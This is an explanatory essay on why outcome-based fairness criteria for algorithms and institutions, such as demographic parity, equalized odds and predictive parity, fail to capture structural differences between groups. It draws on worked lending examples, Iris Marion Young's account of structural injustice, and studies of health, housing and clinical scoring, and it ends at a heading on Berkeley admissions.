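# Why outcome-based fairness criteria fail to account for structural differences between groups

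## What do outcome-based criteria measure, and what is a structural difference?

An outcome-based fairness criterion compares how a result is distributed across groups at one time, regardless of what produced it. A firm passes one such test if it hires men and women at the same rate, and a bank passes another if it rejects the same share of creditworthy applicants in two districts. Employers, regulators and researchers apply these tests to hiring, lending, school admission and bail, and the arithmetic is the same whether a clerk or a statistical model made the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes the resemblance between equal selection rates and the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a rule that is neutral on its face may be unlawful because of its effect on a group.

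Critics of outcome-based fairness criteria object that groups often differ structurally, meaning in the lasting conditions that shape their results, such as schools, housing, wealth, rules and norms. Two groups can have the same hiring rate even though members of one faced far more obstacles, which the rate does not measure. The objection owes most to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, but parts of it are statistical and parts economic, and some parts could be right even if others are wrong. Judging them requires being precise about what the criteria measure and what makes a difference between groups structural.

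### Decisions, errors and what happens afterwards

The word "outcome" has three meanings in this debate, and people switch between them. It can mean the decision, such as who gets a loan. It can mean an error, such as refusing someone who would have repaid or approving someone who defaults. It can also mean the downstream outcome, which is how people fare afterwards, such as whether the loan helped them buy a home or ruined their credit.

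Decisions, errors and downstream outcomes differ in how hard they are to observe. Anyone with the files can count decisions. Identifying errors requires knowing the true result, which nobody can observe for refused applicants because they never had a loan to repay. Downstream outcomes are harder still to measure, because the effect of a loan is the difference between the borrower's life with it and the life the same person would have had without it.

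Most well-known fairness criteria concern decisions and errors. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that such criteria build in the decision-maker's interests, chiefly profit, and proposes studying the causal effect of automated decisions on the distribution of welfare within and between groups. This objection concerns which outcomes to measure, so someone can accept it and still favor outcome-based criteria.

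The choice matters because the same error can hurt or help. Suppose a risk score wrongly flags more Black inmates than white inmates as likely to reoffend. The error harms the people wrongly flagged if it leads to longer detention, but helps them if it gives them access to beneficial services. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this contrast to explain why some philosophers refuse to assess a score apart from its use.

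### The criteria in words and formulas

The three symbols used here follow the notation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025). *A* is the group a person belongs to. *D* is the decision, with *D* = 1 for a loan and *D* = 0 for a refusal. *Y* is the true result, with *Y* = 1 for someone who would repay. P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*) means the share of people in group *a* who get a loan; the condition after the bar limits which people are counted.

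The base rate is P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*), the share of a group that would repay. It describes the applicants before any lender makes a decision.

Demographic parity holds when P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*) is the same for every group, meaning that selection rates are equal. It concerns decisions alone and does not involve *Y*.

True positive rates are equal when P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*) is the same for every group, which means that the same share of people who would repay get loans in each group. This criterion is about errors, because the rest of the people who would repay are good borrowers whom the lender turned away. Machine learning researchers call it "equality of opportunity", but philosophers use that phrase much more broadly, to include whether people had a fair chance to become good borrowers.

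Equal precision, also called predictive parity, holds when P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *A* = *a*) is the same for every group, so that the same share of borrowers repays in each group. This criterion also concerns errors, but from the lender's perspective.

The false positive rate, P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = *a*), is the share of those who would not repay who get a loan. Equalized odds means that true positive rates and false positive rates are both equal across groups. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto set out three more general conditions as statements of statistical independence. "Independence" means that the decision does not vary with the group. "Separation" means that it does not vary with the group among people with the same true result, and "sufficiency" means that the true result does not vary with the group among people who got the same decision. For a yes-or-no decision, independence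 is demographic parity and separation is equalized odds. Equal precision is the part of sufficiency that applies to the people selected.

None of these formulas includes a variable for downstream outcomes. *Y* comes close, but it records whether the lender was repaid, not how the loan affected the borrower, who may have skipped meals to repay in full.

### A lending example

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In the first group, 60 would repay; in the second, 30 would. A lender approves the 50 applicants in each group who are most likely to repay. To rule out prediction errors, assume the lender ranks everyone who would repay above everyone who would not.

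| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay (base rate) | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Receive a loan (selection rate) | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| Receive a loan and repay | 50 | 30 |
| Receive a loan and default | 0 | 20 |
| Would repay but get no loan | 10 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 50 of 60 (83%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Precision | 50 of 50 (100%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

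Demographic parity holds exactly. The other two criteria fail, in opposite directions. Ten good borrowers in the first group go without, while no good borrower in the second group does. Every borrower in the first group repays, and two in five in the second default. (What those twenty defaults do to the people who default is a downstream matter, and the table has no row for it.)

The lender could try to fix this by lending to everyone who would repay and nobody else. True positive rates and precision would then be 100% in both groups. But 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would get loans, so the lending would no longer satisfy demographic parity.

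The reason is a piece of bookkeeping. For any group,

precision × selection rate = true positive rate × base rate.

Both sides equal the share of the whole group that gets a loan and repays it. In the table, that is 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.83 × 0.60 = 0.50 for the first group and 0.60 × 0.50 = 1.00 × 0.30 = 0.30 for the second. If base rates differ, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ, unless no good borrower gets a loan. Better ranking would not remove this constraint, since the lender in the example already ranks perfectly.

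A related conflict made the subject famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) recounts that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled "high risk" about twice as often as white ones. Defenders of the score replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. That year Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, showed that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both kinds of test.

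The lending example shows why once the lender is fallible. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% and precision is 80% in both groups. In the first group, 48 of the 60 good borrowers get loans, along with 12 people who will default. In the second group, 24 of the 30 good borrowers get loans, along with 6 who will default. So the lender wrongly approves 12 of the 40 bad risks in the first group, which is 30%, and 6 of the 70 in the second, about 9%. In general,

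false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate).

If true positive rates and precision are equal across groups, the last factor still varies with the base rate, so the false positive rate does too. In COMPAS, a "positive" is a prediction of reoffending, so the group with the higher recorded rate of reoffending has a higher false positive rate. Perfect prediction would remove this conflict, because precision would be 1 and there would be no false positives. Demographic parity would still fail when base rates differ, as in the example of 60 and 30 loans.

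This analysis takes the base rate as given. The 60 and the 30 might reflect wages, a factory closure, a history of predatory lending, bad record-keeping or the luck of a small sample, and every figure in the table would be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a gap in base rates should lead us to ask whether the data are accurate, what caused the gap, and whether the cause matters to fairness. A lender can satisfy any of the criteria without answering any of these questions. Ben Green and Lily Hu objected in 2018 that calling a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory", and Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) argues for a move from formal to substantive fairness. This criticism doesn't affect the theorem, but it casts doubt on how much of fairness the conflicting quantities capture.

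### Young on structure and structural injustice

Iris Marion Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, builds her account on the example of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. Her commute on two buses takes more than three hours a day. When a developer buys her run-down building to turn it into condominiums, she has to move and looks for an apartment closer to work. The few apartments near the mall cost too much, and those she can afford are mostly on the other side of the city, so she uses her savings for the down payment on a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from her job, but securing it requires a deposit of three months' rent. She has already spent her savings on the car, so she may now become homeless.

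Nobody has done anything unusual, and the agent at the apartment-finding service even goes out of his way to help. Sandy has a steady job and follows the rules, so the trouble is not her fault. Young also denies that it is bad luck like a lightning strike, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is to be expected in a healthy property market with little large-scale non-profit building. She calls the result an injustice because its causes are social. She grants that some people will contest this judgment and assumes it for the rest of the lecture, but her description of how Sandy ended up in this situation does not depend on it.

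Young uses "structure" to mean the institutional rules and routines, the resources people can call on, and the physical surroundings that form the fairly stable setting in which individuals act. In Sandy's case, these include the deposit rule, her savings, and the highways and rail lines that planners laid down decades ago. Young also includes the large-scale results of many people's actions, which often match nobody's intention and become part of the setting for later actions. She stresses that a structure exists only in what people do, not as a thing apart from them. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because others think suburbs are more comfortable. As households act on that belief, suburbs gain better shops and schools while some city districts lose residents and money, which makes the belief truer and helps make the suburbs too expensive for Sandy.

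*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) gives the fullest definition of structural injustice. Structural injustice exists when institutions together put large categories of people under "a systematic threat of domination or deprivation" of the means to develop and use their capacities, while the same processes enable others to dominate or give them plentiful resources. Young distinguishes this from an individual's wrongful act and from deliberate state repression. Every social structure constrains some choices and makes others possible, so constraint alone is not unjust. The injustice lies in how a structure does this and how that affects people's opportunities.

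In the introduction to their collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Jude Browne and Maeve McKeown disagree about how much the absence of a culprit should matter in defining structural injustice. Browne thinks untraceability could be a defining feature. McKeown counts some cases as structural even though powerful agents could fix them but fail to, or perpetuate them because they benefit. Cases without a culprit are hard to audit because inspecting any single decision-maker may reveal nothing wrong.

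Sandy is white, and her position as a tenant with little money puts her at risk. Fairness criteria usually compare groups defined by race or sex, so we need to explain how position relates to group. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young connects the two through residential segregation in American cities. Discriminatory behaviour and policy confine many people of colour to certain neighbourhoods. Owners there let buildings decay and investors stay away. Politicians attend more to affluent districts, so schools and fire protection suffer, and large employers close nearby and open in distant suburbs. Many Black and Latino children grow up with poor schooling and few prospects of work. When they apply for loans twenty years later, a gap of 60 to 30 could arise even if the lender treats similar applicants alike.

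Kasirzadeh applies an outcome-based criterion to a structural problem in a story modelled on Sandy's. A technology company's growth drives up rents in a city, and a tenant, Mandy, receives an eviction notice. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans, using an algorithm that satisfies an equal-opportunity criterion. Mandy gets the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice, but rents stay the same. Kasirzadeh expects Mandy's debts to mount until she is worse off than before, though this is a guess about an invented borrower and would depend on the terms of the loan. Whether or not that happens, the company has met the criterion without changing the housing market that made Mandy need a loan. Kasirzadeh attributes this problem to the distributive idea of justice behind most such criteria, an idea Young had criticised long before.

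### Telling structure from statistics and from preference

Many gaps between groups are not structural. If a lender groups loan applicants by the first letter of their surname, some groups will repay better than others this year. No rule or lack of resources maintains that gap, and a different group will probably do best next year. Young distinguishes an aggregate, which an outsider assembles by some attribute, as insurers do with smokers, from a structural group, whose members hold similar positions in relations that shape their prospects. Public health researchers make a similar distinction. *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* (2014) quotes a group of epidemiologists who define equity as the absence of *systematic* disparities between socially advantaged and disadvantaged groups, rather than the absence of every disparity.

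Browne and McKeown summarise the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's four conditions for structural injustice: a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and an identifiable reason to think the harm unjust. Without that reason, Wolff speaks only of structural harm. In the lending example, base rates of 30% and 60% establish a gap. Someone who calls the gap structural still has to explain what sustains it, and needs a further argument to call it unjust.

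Preferences are harder to separate from structural differences. If fewer people in one group want a loan or a certain job, unequal selection rates may simply reflect that. Young, drawing on the philosopher Susan Okin, replies that many apparent preferences look different once one sees the options behind them. Women do most unpaid care work, and a given woman may well choose it. But her upbringing disposed her to it, her partner's job may pay better or leave him little time for care, and good jobs are designed for someone free to work forty hours a week all year round. Young borrows an image from the philosopher Marilyn Frye, in which someone who studies a birdcage one wire at a time cannot understand why the bird does not fly away.

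If both groups faced the same options, costs and expectations, a difference due to preference alone should persist, while a structural one should shrink. Nobody can test this cleanly on a whole society. A critic who treats every preference as a product of structure also makes the claim impossible to check. Young does not go that far. She holds that social positions constrain people without determining how their lives turn out, and that some people with every advantage waste it.

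### Three claims to test

The case against relying on outcome-based criteria comes down to three claims. They need different kinds of evidence.

1. Equal outcomes can mask disadvantage. Young holds that people who got past more obstacles are not the equals of those who faced fewer, even if at a given time their incomes, authority or prestige are about the same. This is partly a moral claim. A defender of outcome criteria can answer that the remaining inequality is one more outcome, which somebody should have measured.

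2. Outcome figures do not identify causes. Here a single pair of different processes with identical figures is enough to make the point. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes one such process: a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, the two effects cancel, and its selection rates match those of a model that does neither. How far richer data can narrow down the causes is a separate and harder question.

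3. Parity at one time need not last. If whatever produced the gap is still at work, equal rates this year may give way to unequal ones later. But loans, jobs and school places are themselves among the things that shape a group's position, so imposed parity might also wear the gap away. Young's picture of structures as processes that people keep re-enacting gives a reason to expect the gap to return. It does not settle the matter, because the lender's decisions are part of the process too.

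## How can groups with equal outcomes be unequally placed?

Two groups can match on one measure and differ on something it leaves out. Most of the good evidence on how often this happens comes from health and housing, where researchers have been able to go back and measure what was left out. It can happen in at least five ways, which are worth distinguishing because a correction that helps with one does damage in another.

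Most outcomes in these cases are downstream ones, such as degrees, incomes and lifespans. Only the hospital risk score is used, like the lender's rule, to select people for something.

### The same success can cost one group more

Psychologists speak of "skin-deep resilience" when young people from poor homes do well at school, stay out of trouble and feel well, yet have worse physical health than similar young people who do less well. The proposed explanation is that getting through a badly funded school, helping to support a family and putting up with discrimination take nearly constant self-control, and the strain may keep stress hormones high when they should rise and fall.

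*Self-control forecasts better psychosocial outcomes but faster epigenetic aging in low-SES youth* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2015) builds on a 2013 study by Gene Brody and colleagues, who followed rural Black American children, many of them living below the poverty line, for eight years. Teachers rated the children's self-control from ages 11 to 13. At 19, those with higher ratings had fewer depressive symptoms, used fewer drugs and broke fewer rules, but they scored worse on a combined measure of obesity, blood pressure and stress hormones.

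Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 292 Black teenagers in rural Georgia, about 44% of them from families below the poverty line. They measured self-control and family disadvantage from ages 17 to 19 and tracked mood, aggression and substance use up to age 20. When the participants were 22, the researchers estimated their "epigenetic age" from blood samples. Chemical tags on DNA change with age regularly enough that researchers can use a formula to estimate someone's age from them, and people whose estimated age is higher than their real age tend to die sooner.

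Teenagers with more self-control had better mood and behaviour at every level of disadvantage, but the link between self-control and epigenetic age, measured in blood, varied with disadvantage. High self-control went with an epigenetic age 1.5 to 2.3 years higher among the more disadvantaged, depending on the formula, and 0.3 to 2.1 years lower among the less disadvantaged. Two young people could therefore reach 20 with equally good mood and behaviour while one was ageing faster than peers with less self-control and the other more slowly.

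The study had only one small sample. It also took no blood in adolescence, so the researchers could not observe the ageing as it happened. They found that neither body weight nor general life stress explained the pattern, but they acknowledge that the clock may partly reflect maturation in people this young. At the sample's typical level of disadvantage, self-control and epigenetic age were unrelated. *Self-control is associated with health-relevant disparities in buccal DNA-methylation measures* reports no significant link in children and adolescents either. In its other sample, of 333 people, lower self-control was associated with faster ageing on two of three clocks, but the association was no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. These findings give no support to the idea that self-control is harmful in general, though they do not refute Miller and colleagues, whose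 claim concerns the most disadvantaged.

Lauren Gaydosh, Kathleen Mullan Harris and colleagues tested the idea on college degrees, a result that universities do count. They followed more than 13,000 American adolescents into adulthood and measured early disadvantage by their families, neighbourhoods and schools, according to the Carolina Population Center, where Harris works. Graduates of every background were less depressed than non-graduates, UNC Research (2017) reports. White graduates also had less metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that raises the risk of heart disease, stroke and diabetes. Among Black and Hispanic people from disadvantaged backgrounds, graduates had more of it than non-graduates. The radio station WUNC reports a difference of roughly 9 percentage points for Black graduates. Harris warned against reading this as advice to avoid college. The study covered health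 only in young adulthood.

People who finish college despite disadvantage differ in many other ways from those who do not, so the degree itself may not be the cause. But *Family Disadvantage, Education, and Health Outcomes Among Black Youths* reports the same pattern in a longer study of 329 people over 20 years. At 31, graduates from poor homes had better mental health than non-graduates from poor homes, but more metabolic syndrome and more signs of inflammation, even after adjusting for earlier body mass. Graduates from better-off homes did well on both the mental and physical measures. Everyone in the sample was Black, so race alone cannot explain the difference.

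The psychological part of the pattern is less settled than these studies suggest. *Unequal Gain of Equal Resources across Racial Groups* lists findings that a good education did not lower depressive symptoms among Black Americans, and one that it predicted an increase among Black men.

A university would see none of this by comparing graduation rates by background. It would have to test its graduates' metabolic health some years later. Comparing graduates from poor and rich homes would reveal a gap, and comparing graduates from poor homes with people from similar homes who never enrolled would help show whether what the graduates went through to earn the degree contributed to that gap.

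### Equality can be the wrong baseline

In *Why health equity?*, Amartya Sen (2002) shows that equal life expectancy for men and women can be a sign of unequal care. Women tend to survive better than men, largely for biological reasons, and female fetuses miscarry less often. More boys than girls are born everywhere, yet women outnumber men in western Europe and North America, where health care has little or no sex bias. Sen holds that women's advantage in life expectancy disappears only in societies that give them worse care, and sometimes worse food, so those societies would meet a criterion of equal life expectancy.

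The reasoning fits in one line. Write a group's life expectancy as *L* = *b* + *c*, where *b* is what the group would reach under some common standard of care and *c* is what its actual care adds or takes away. Then

*L*(women) − *L*(men) = [*b*(women) − *b*(men)] + [*c*(women) − *c*(men)].

If women would live four years longer than men under equal care, but the two groups live equally long, the last bracketed term must be minus four. This means women have lost four years relative to men because of how people treat them. Actual effects on lifespan don't add up this neatly, but the conclusion depends only on better care lengthening life.

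The argument also depends on the four-year figure, which is harder to establish than Sen's brief treatment suggests. *Towards the gender less society* notes that women have more illness than men but still have better expected lifetime health, and that the gap is narrowing. It also cites evidence that gender equality may improve men's health more than women's. If so, part of the usual gap in lifespan comes from how men live, and a society could approach equal lifespans by improving men's health, without neglecting women. Equal lifespans are therefore a reason to check whether women and men with the same illness get the same treatment, and who eats when food is short.

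A standard definition in public health calls a health gap inequitable if it is unnecessary, avoidable and unfair. *The many dimensions of health equity* (Casas-Zamora and Gwatkin, 2002) applies this definition to gender to show that some gaps are not inequitable. Sen's example shows that the absence of a gap can also meet these criteria.

### The same income can buy less

Income is probably the most common measure of whether groups have equal outcomes. Reardon, Fox and Townsend (2015), in *Neighborhood Income Composition by Household Race and Income, 1990–2009*, asked where American households with the same income live. They used counts from the 1990 and 2000 censuses and a survey covering 2007 to 2011, and treated each census tract as a neighbourhood. The census does not publish full tables of income by race and ethnicity for each tract, so they estimated these tables statistically. They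 expressed household income and neighbourhood median income as percentiles of the national distribution so that different years could be compared.

The table gives the median income of the average household's neighbourhood, as a national percentile, for 2007 to 2011.

| Household's own income | White households | Black households | Hispanic households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 43.4 | 31.3 | 36.2 |
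| 50th percentile | 50.1 | 42.2 | 45.2 |
| 90th percentile | 64.3 | 57.1 | 59.5 |

A Black household in the middle of the income distribution typically had slightly poorer neighbours than a white household near the bottom. White households earning $11,800 a year and Black households earning roughly $60,000 lived in neighbourhoods with about the same median income.

Differences between cities do not fully explain the Black–white gap, which persists within metropolitan areas. They do explain the figures for Asian households, whose neighbourhoods were richer than those of white households with the same income nationally but not, in general, within the same metropolitan area. Across the 250 largest metropolitan areas, the Black–white gap averaged 11.3 percentile points for households at the 10th percentile, 9.3 at the 50th and 7.2 at the 90th. The gap ranged from practically none in some areas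 to 20 to 30 points in others. In the areas with the widest gaps, according to the LSE's *Black and Hispanic households tend to live in much poorer neighborhoods*, middle-income white households lived in neighbourhoods with 1.8 times the median income of those where similar Black households lived.

The gap had also shrunk somewhat. For households at the 90th percentile it fell from 10.9 points in 1990 to 7.2.

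Whether the same income *buys* less is a further question. White households have more wealth on average, which they can use for a down payment. Reardon and colleagues cite work showing that wealth explains only part of the pattern, and they list other likely causes: household structure, discrimination, the location of subsidised housing, and preferences about where to live. A family that chooses a poorer district to be near relatives has not been disadvantaged in the same way as one that an estate agent steered there. Evidence on the harm from poorer neighbourhoods is also mixed. Moving to Opportunity, an American housing programme, showed little effect of neighbourhood poverty on many outcomes for children and families, while studies of long exposure found strong effects on schooling and teenage pregnancy.

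Comparing neighbourhood income among households with equal incomes reveals the difference between groups, and wealth is the next measure to add. A comparison of pay would show neither.

### The measure can be a distorted proxy

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

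The score predicted medical costs almost equally well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. The score would therefore have passed a test of whether a given score meant the same cost for each group.

Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same average costs, but Black patients had more chronic conditions on average. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Their costs could be similar despite this difference because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions.

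All these patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the shortfall. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, work and childcare, which make appointments harder for poorer people to keep, and to how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust them. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. The study of the score does not establish how much each of these factors matters, but it still shows that spending was a poor stand-in for need.

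The researchers then trained new scores on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. When the score predicted cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions score was less effective at identifying patients with high costs, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost score. Doctors' judgement had corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random enrolment at each level of the original score would have produced. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that moving away from predicting cost or illness alone cut the bias by 84%.

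### A group-specific norm can hide the gap

A lung test measures how much air someone can blow out. Doctors usually read the result as "percent predicted", which is the measured volume divided by the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the expected volume commonly also depended on race. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* explains that Black people's measured lung function is 12% to 15% lower than that of white people of the same age, sex and height, and that a set of equations published in 2012 for worldwide use built in differences of this kind.

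Suppose the norm for a white man is 4.00 litres and the norm for a Black man of the same age and height is 13% lower, at 3.48 litres (the volumes are invented). If the white man blows 3.20 litres and the Black man 2.78, both score 80%, because dividing each man's volume by the norm for his race removes the difference between them. With a single norm of 3.80 litres, the white man would score 84% and the Black man 73%.

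Separate norms were meant to spare healthy people a false diagnosis, on the assumption that their lower lung volumes were innate and harmless. The evidence on harm counts against this. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reports that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race, and that adjusting for race does not improve the prediction of clinical events. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* considers childhood pollution, poor nutrition and other conditions more plausible causes than innate differences. If a group grew up near more traffic, a norm based on its "healthy non-smokers" would include the effects of that traffic.

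In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended replacing the race-specific equations with a race-neutral one, and *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* now gives laboratories the same advice. Mass General Brigham reports that a team of physicians and researchers also won changes to the American Medical Association's guides for rating permanent impairment. In a cohort of Black and white patients, *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the new equations raised the number of Black patients classified as having restricted lungs by nearly 40%. At a clinic for underserved patients, *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that the change led to fewer normal results among Black patients and more among white and Hispanic patients.

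The national projections are less certain. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* gives an estimate that 3.2 million Americans would be reclassified for obstructive lung disease, about 2.6 million of them newly diagnosed, with billions of dollars possibly going to different people. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which bases disability benefits partly on such tests, has questioned the estimates. A lower score may bring a person treatment or compensation, but it can also keep an applicant out of the fire service.

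In this case the further measurement was always available, because every percentage was calculated from a volume in litres. The case fits awkwardly with Sen's example, though. He asks us to expect women and men to have different lifespans, while the lung specialists have stopped expecting Black and white patients to have different lung volumes. Anyone who always used separate baselines, or never did, would get one of the two cases wrong. Telling them apart requires a view about why the groups differ and whether the difference does harm.

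### Would measuring a better outcome be enough?

A defender of outcome-based criteria can accept these findings without giving up the criteria. Researchers found each hidden difference by measuring something else, so the mistake was to stop measuring too early. On this view, the solution to a misleading outcome is to measure more outcomes.

For the hospital score, the reply is very nearly right. Replacing cost with illness as the score's target almost doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, and this required neither housing reform nor an agreed theory of justice. A small doubt remains, because patients who rarely see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses, so counts of chronic conditions may understate illness among Black patients, as costs did. Obermeyer and colleagues checked blood pressure, blood sugar and other clinical measures, and found Black patients sicker on those too at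 the same score, but these measures also depend on patients coming in to be tested.

The reply also handles neighbourhoods well. Once neighbourhood income is on the list of outcomes, the gap between the groups is plain. The list could also include wealth, the quality of local schools, and how long a family waits for subsidised housing. These are the lasting conditions that critics mean by structure, so a defender who counts them all as outcomes has accepted most of what the critics wanted measured. That may be a reasonable position, but it goes far beyond comparing hiring rates.

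The evidence in the lung case comes mostly from tests of lung volume and data on later mortality. That may be enough for diagnosis, since a doctor wants to know who is likely to fall ill, whatever the cause. Compensation is harder, because an insurer paying for lungs damaged at work needs to know what the worker's lungs would have been like without the job. Neither a race-specific norm nor a race-neutral one gives that for an individual. A test from before the worker started the job would come much closer.

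With skin-deep resilience, the answer depends on what one thinks was wrong. If the wrong is damaged health, a blood test can detect it and it belongs on the list of outcomes. If a pill undid that damage, graduates from poor homes would be as healthy as everyone else, but they would still have spent years getting past obstacles that their classmates never met. Young would say the two groups were still not equals. More data would not settle the disagreement between Young and a defender of outcome-based criteria, who could add "strain" to the list or say that obstacles no longer matter if they have no lasting effect on anyone's life.

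Sen's example is the hardest to resolve by adding outcomes to the list. Suppose the list includes both lifespan and care. If women and men receive equal care, women live longer because of the difference in *b*. If they live equally long, women must be getting worse care. The longer list reveals this conflict but provides no basis for choosing which equality to give up.

Health economists still disagree about this. Alan Williams argued that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", which he set at 60 quality-adjusted years of life. He estimated that nearly 80% of British women would reach it but fewer than 60% of men, and concluded that men were being treated unfairly. Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff held that care should go wherever it brings people's health closest to equality. Sen replies that both views, taken strictly, would require a clinic to favour a man over a woman with the same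 treatable illness. He thinks this is wrong because fair treatment matters in itself, apart from its effect on health. But he does not give fair treatment absolute priority, and he accepts that using several standards together will sometimes leave two situations unranked.

The care received by people with the same illness is formally an outcome too, and requiring it to be equal across groups resembles requiring equal true positive rates, which compare people with the same true result. But the reason for preferring equal care to equal lifespans is an idea about how a clinic ought to treat each patient, and that idea can't be derived from lifespan data.

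Testing a long list of measures can also produce false positives. An auditor who checks twenty unrelated measures at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one gap even if the groups do not differ (1 − 0.95²⁰), so someone has to choose which measures deserve attention. Obermeyer and colleagues had good reason to compare cost with illness, because earlier research had shown that Black patients received less care for the same need. They chose that comparison using knowledge of how a group lives, which an outcome criterion alone does not provide.

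Sen gives one more example of a problem that the longer list does not solve. A rich man and a poor man have the same painful disease, and only the rich man can afford the cure. Reformers forbid him to buy it, so he stays in pain and spends the money on a yacht. The two men's health is now equal. A list that included wealth would show the yacht, but Sen objects that the same money could have relieved one or both of them. Seeing this requires comparing what happened with an arrangement that nobody tried.

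## Can outcome figures show what caused them?

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal true positive rates as a test of fairness and proved a limit on what such tests can reveal. They call a test "oblivious" if it uses only each person's group, the prediction or score, and the true result. Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision are all oblivious. The proof describes two situations, retold here as two lenders, that most people would judge differently but that no oblivious test can distinguish.

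The first lender sees a marker of each applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home (*X*₁), and a record of their financial activity (*X*₂). The financial record differs between the groups only because repayment does. The most accurate score adds *X*₁ and *X*₂, so applicants with identical financial records get different scores if they come from different groups. Hardt and colleagues say this looks like profiling.

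The second lender sees only wealth, *X*₃. One group is richer, and an applicant's chance of repaying depends on wealth alone. The most accurate score is wealth, so applicants with the same wealth get the same score whatever their group.

To make the records match, code the group *A* and the result *Y* as +1 or −1, with half the applicants in each group. For the first lender, let applicants repay with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*A*)), which is 88% in one group and 12% in the other. Let *X*₂ equal the result plus random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The score is *R* = *A* + *X*₂, and Bayes' rule gives the chance of repayment at each score:

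P(*Y* = 1 | *R*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*R*)).

The second lender's applicants have wealth *X*₃, distributed within each group exactly as *R* was, and they repay with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*X*₃)). Both lenders then have the same share of applicants in each group, the same distribution of scores within each group and the same repayment rate at each score. Together these determine the whole table of groups, scores and results, so the two lenders' tables are identical.

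At the first lender, an applicant who scores 1 and an applicant from the other group who scores −1 could have the same financial record, with the whole difference in their scores due to group. At the second lender, one of them is richer than the other.

Neither score satisfies equalized odds, but subtracting *A* from either one produces a score that does. For the first lender, this means dropping the group marker and relying on the financial record. For the second, it means starting with an applicant's wealth, then deducting a point from one group and adding a point to the other, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". The two corrected tables are also identical, so the tables can't show which method a lender used, whether or not its score satisfies equalized odds.

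Access to the features does not help much unless one knows what they represent. Since *X*₃ could equal *X*₁ + *X*₂, a single dataset could contain all three and be consistent with either explanation. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict a person's group from how much each feature contributed to the first model's decision. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if their selection rates match. This test can expose biases that cancel each other out. But it would flag both of these lenders, because wealth also helps to predict the group, and someone would still have to judge whether relying on wealth is as bad as relying on language.

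Auditors can face this problem with real data. Hardt and colleagues also studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying for loans than others. The scoring formula is proprietary, and features such as the number of bank accounts could reflect culture as well as credit risk. Auditors cannot tell from scores, race and defaults alone how much of the gap came from each source. However, the theorem doesn't establish how often real cases are this ambiguous, and anyone who knows that one lender uses language and the other uses wealth can tell the two apart immediately.

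### Berkeley admissions

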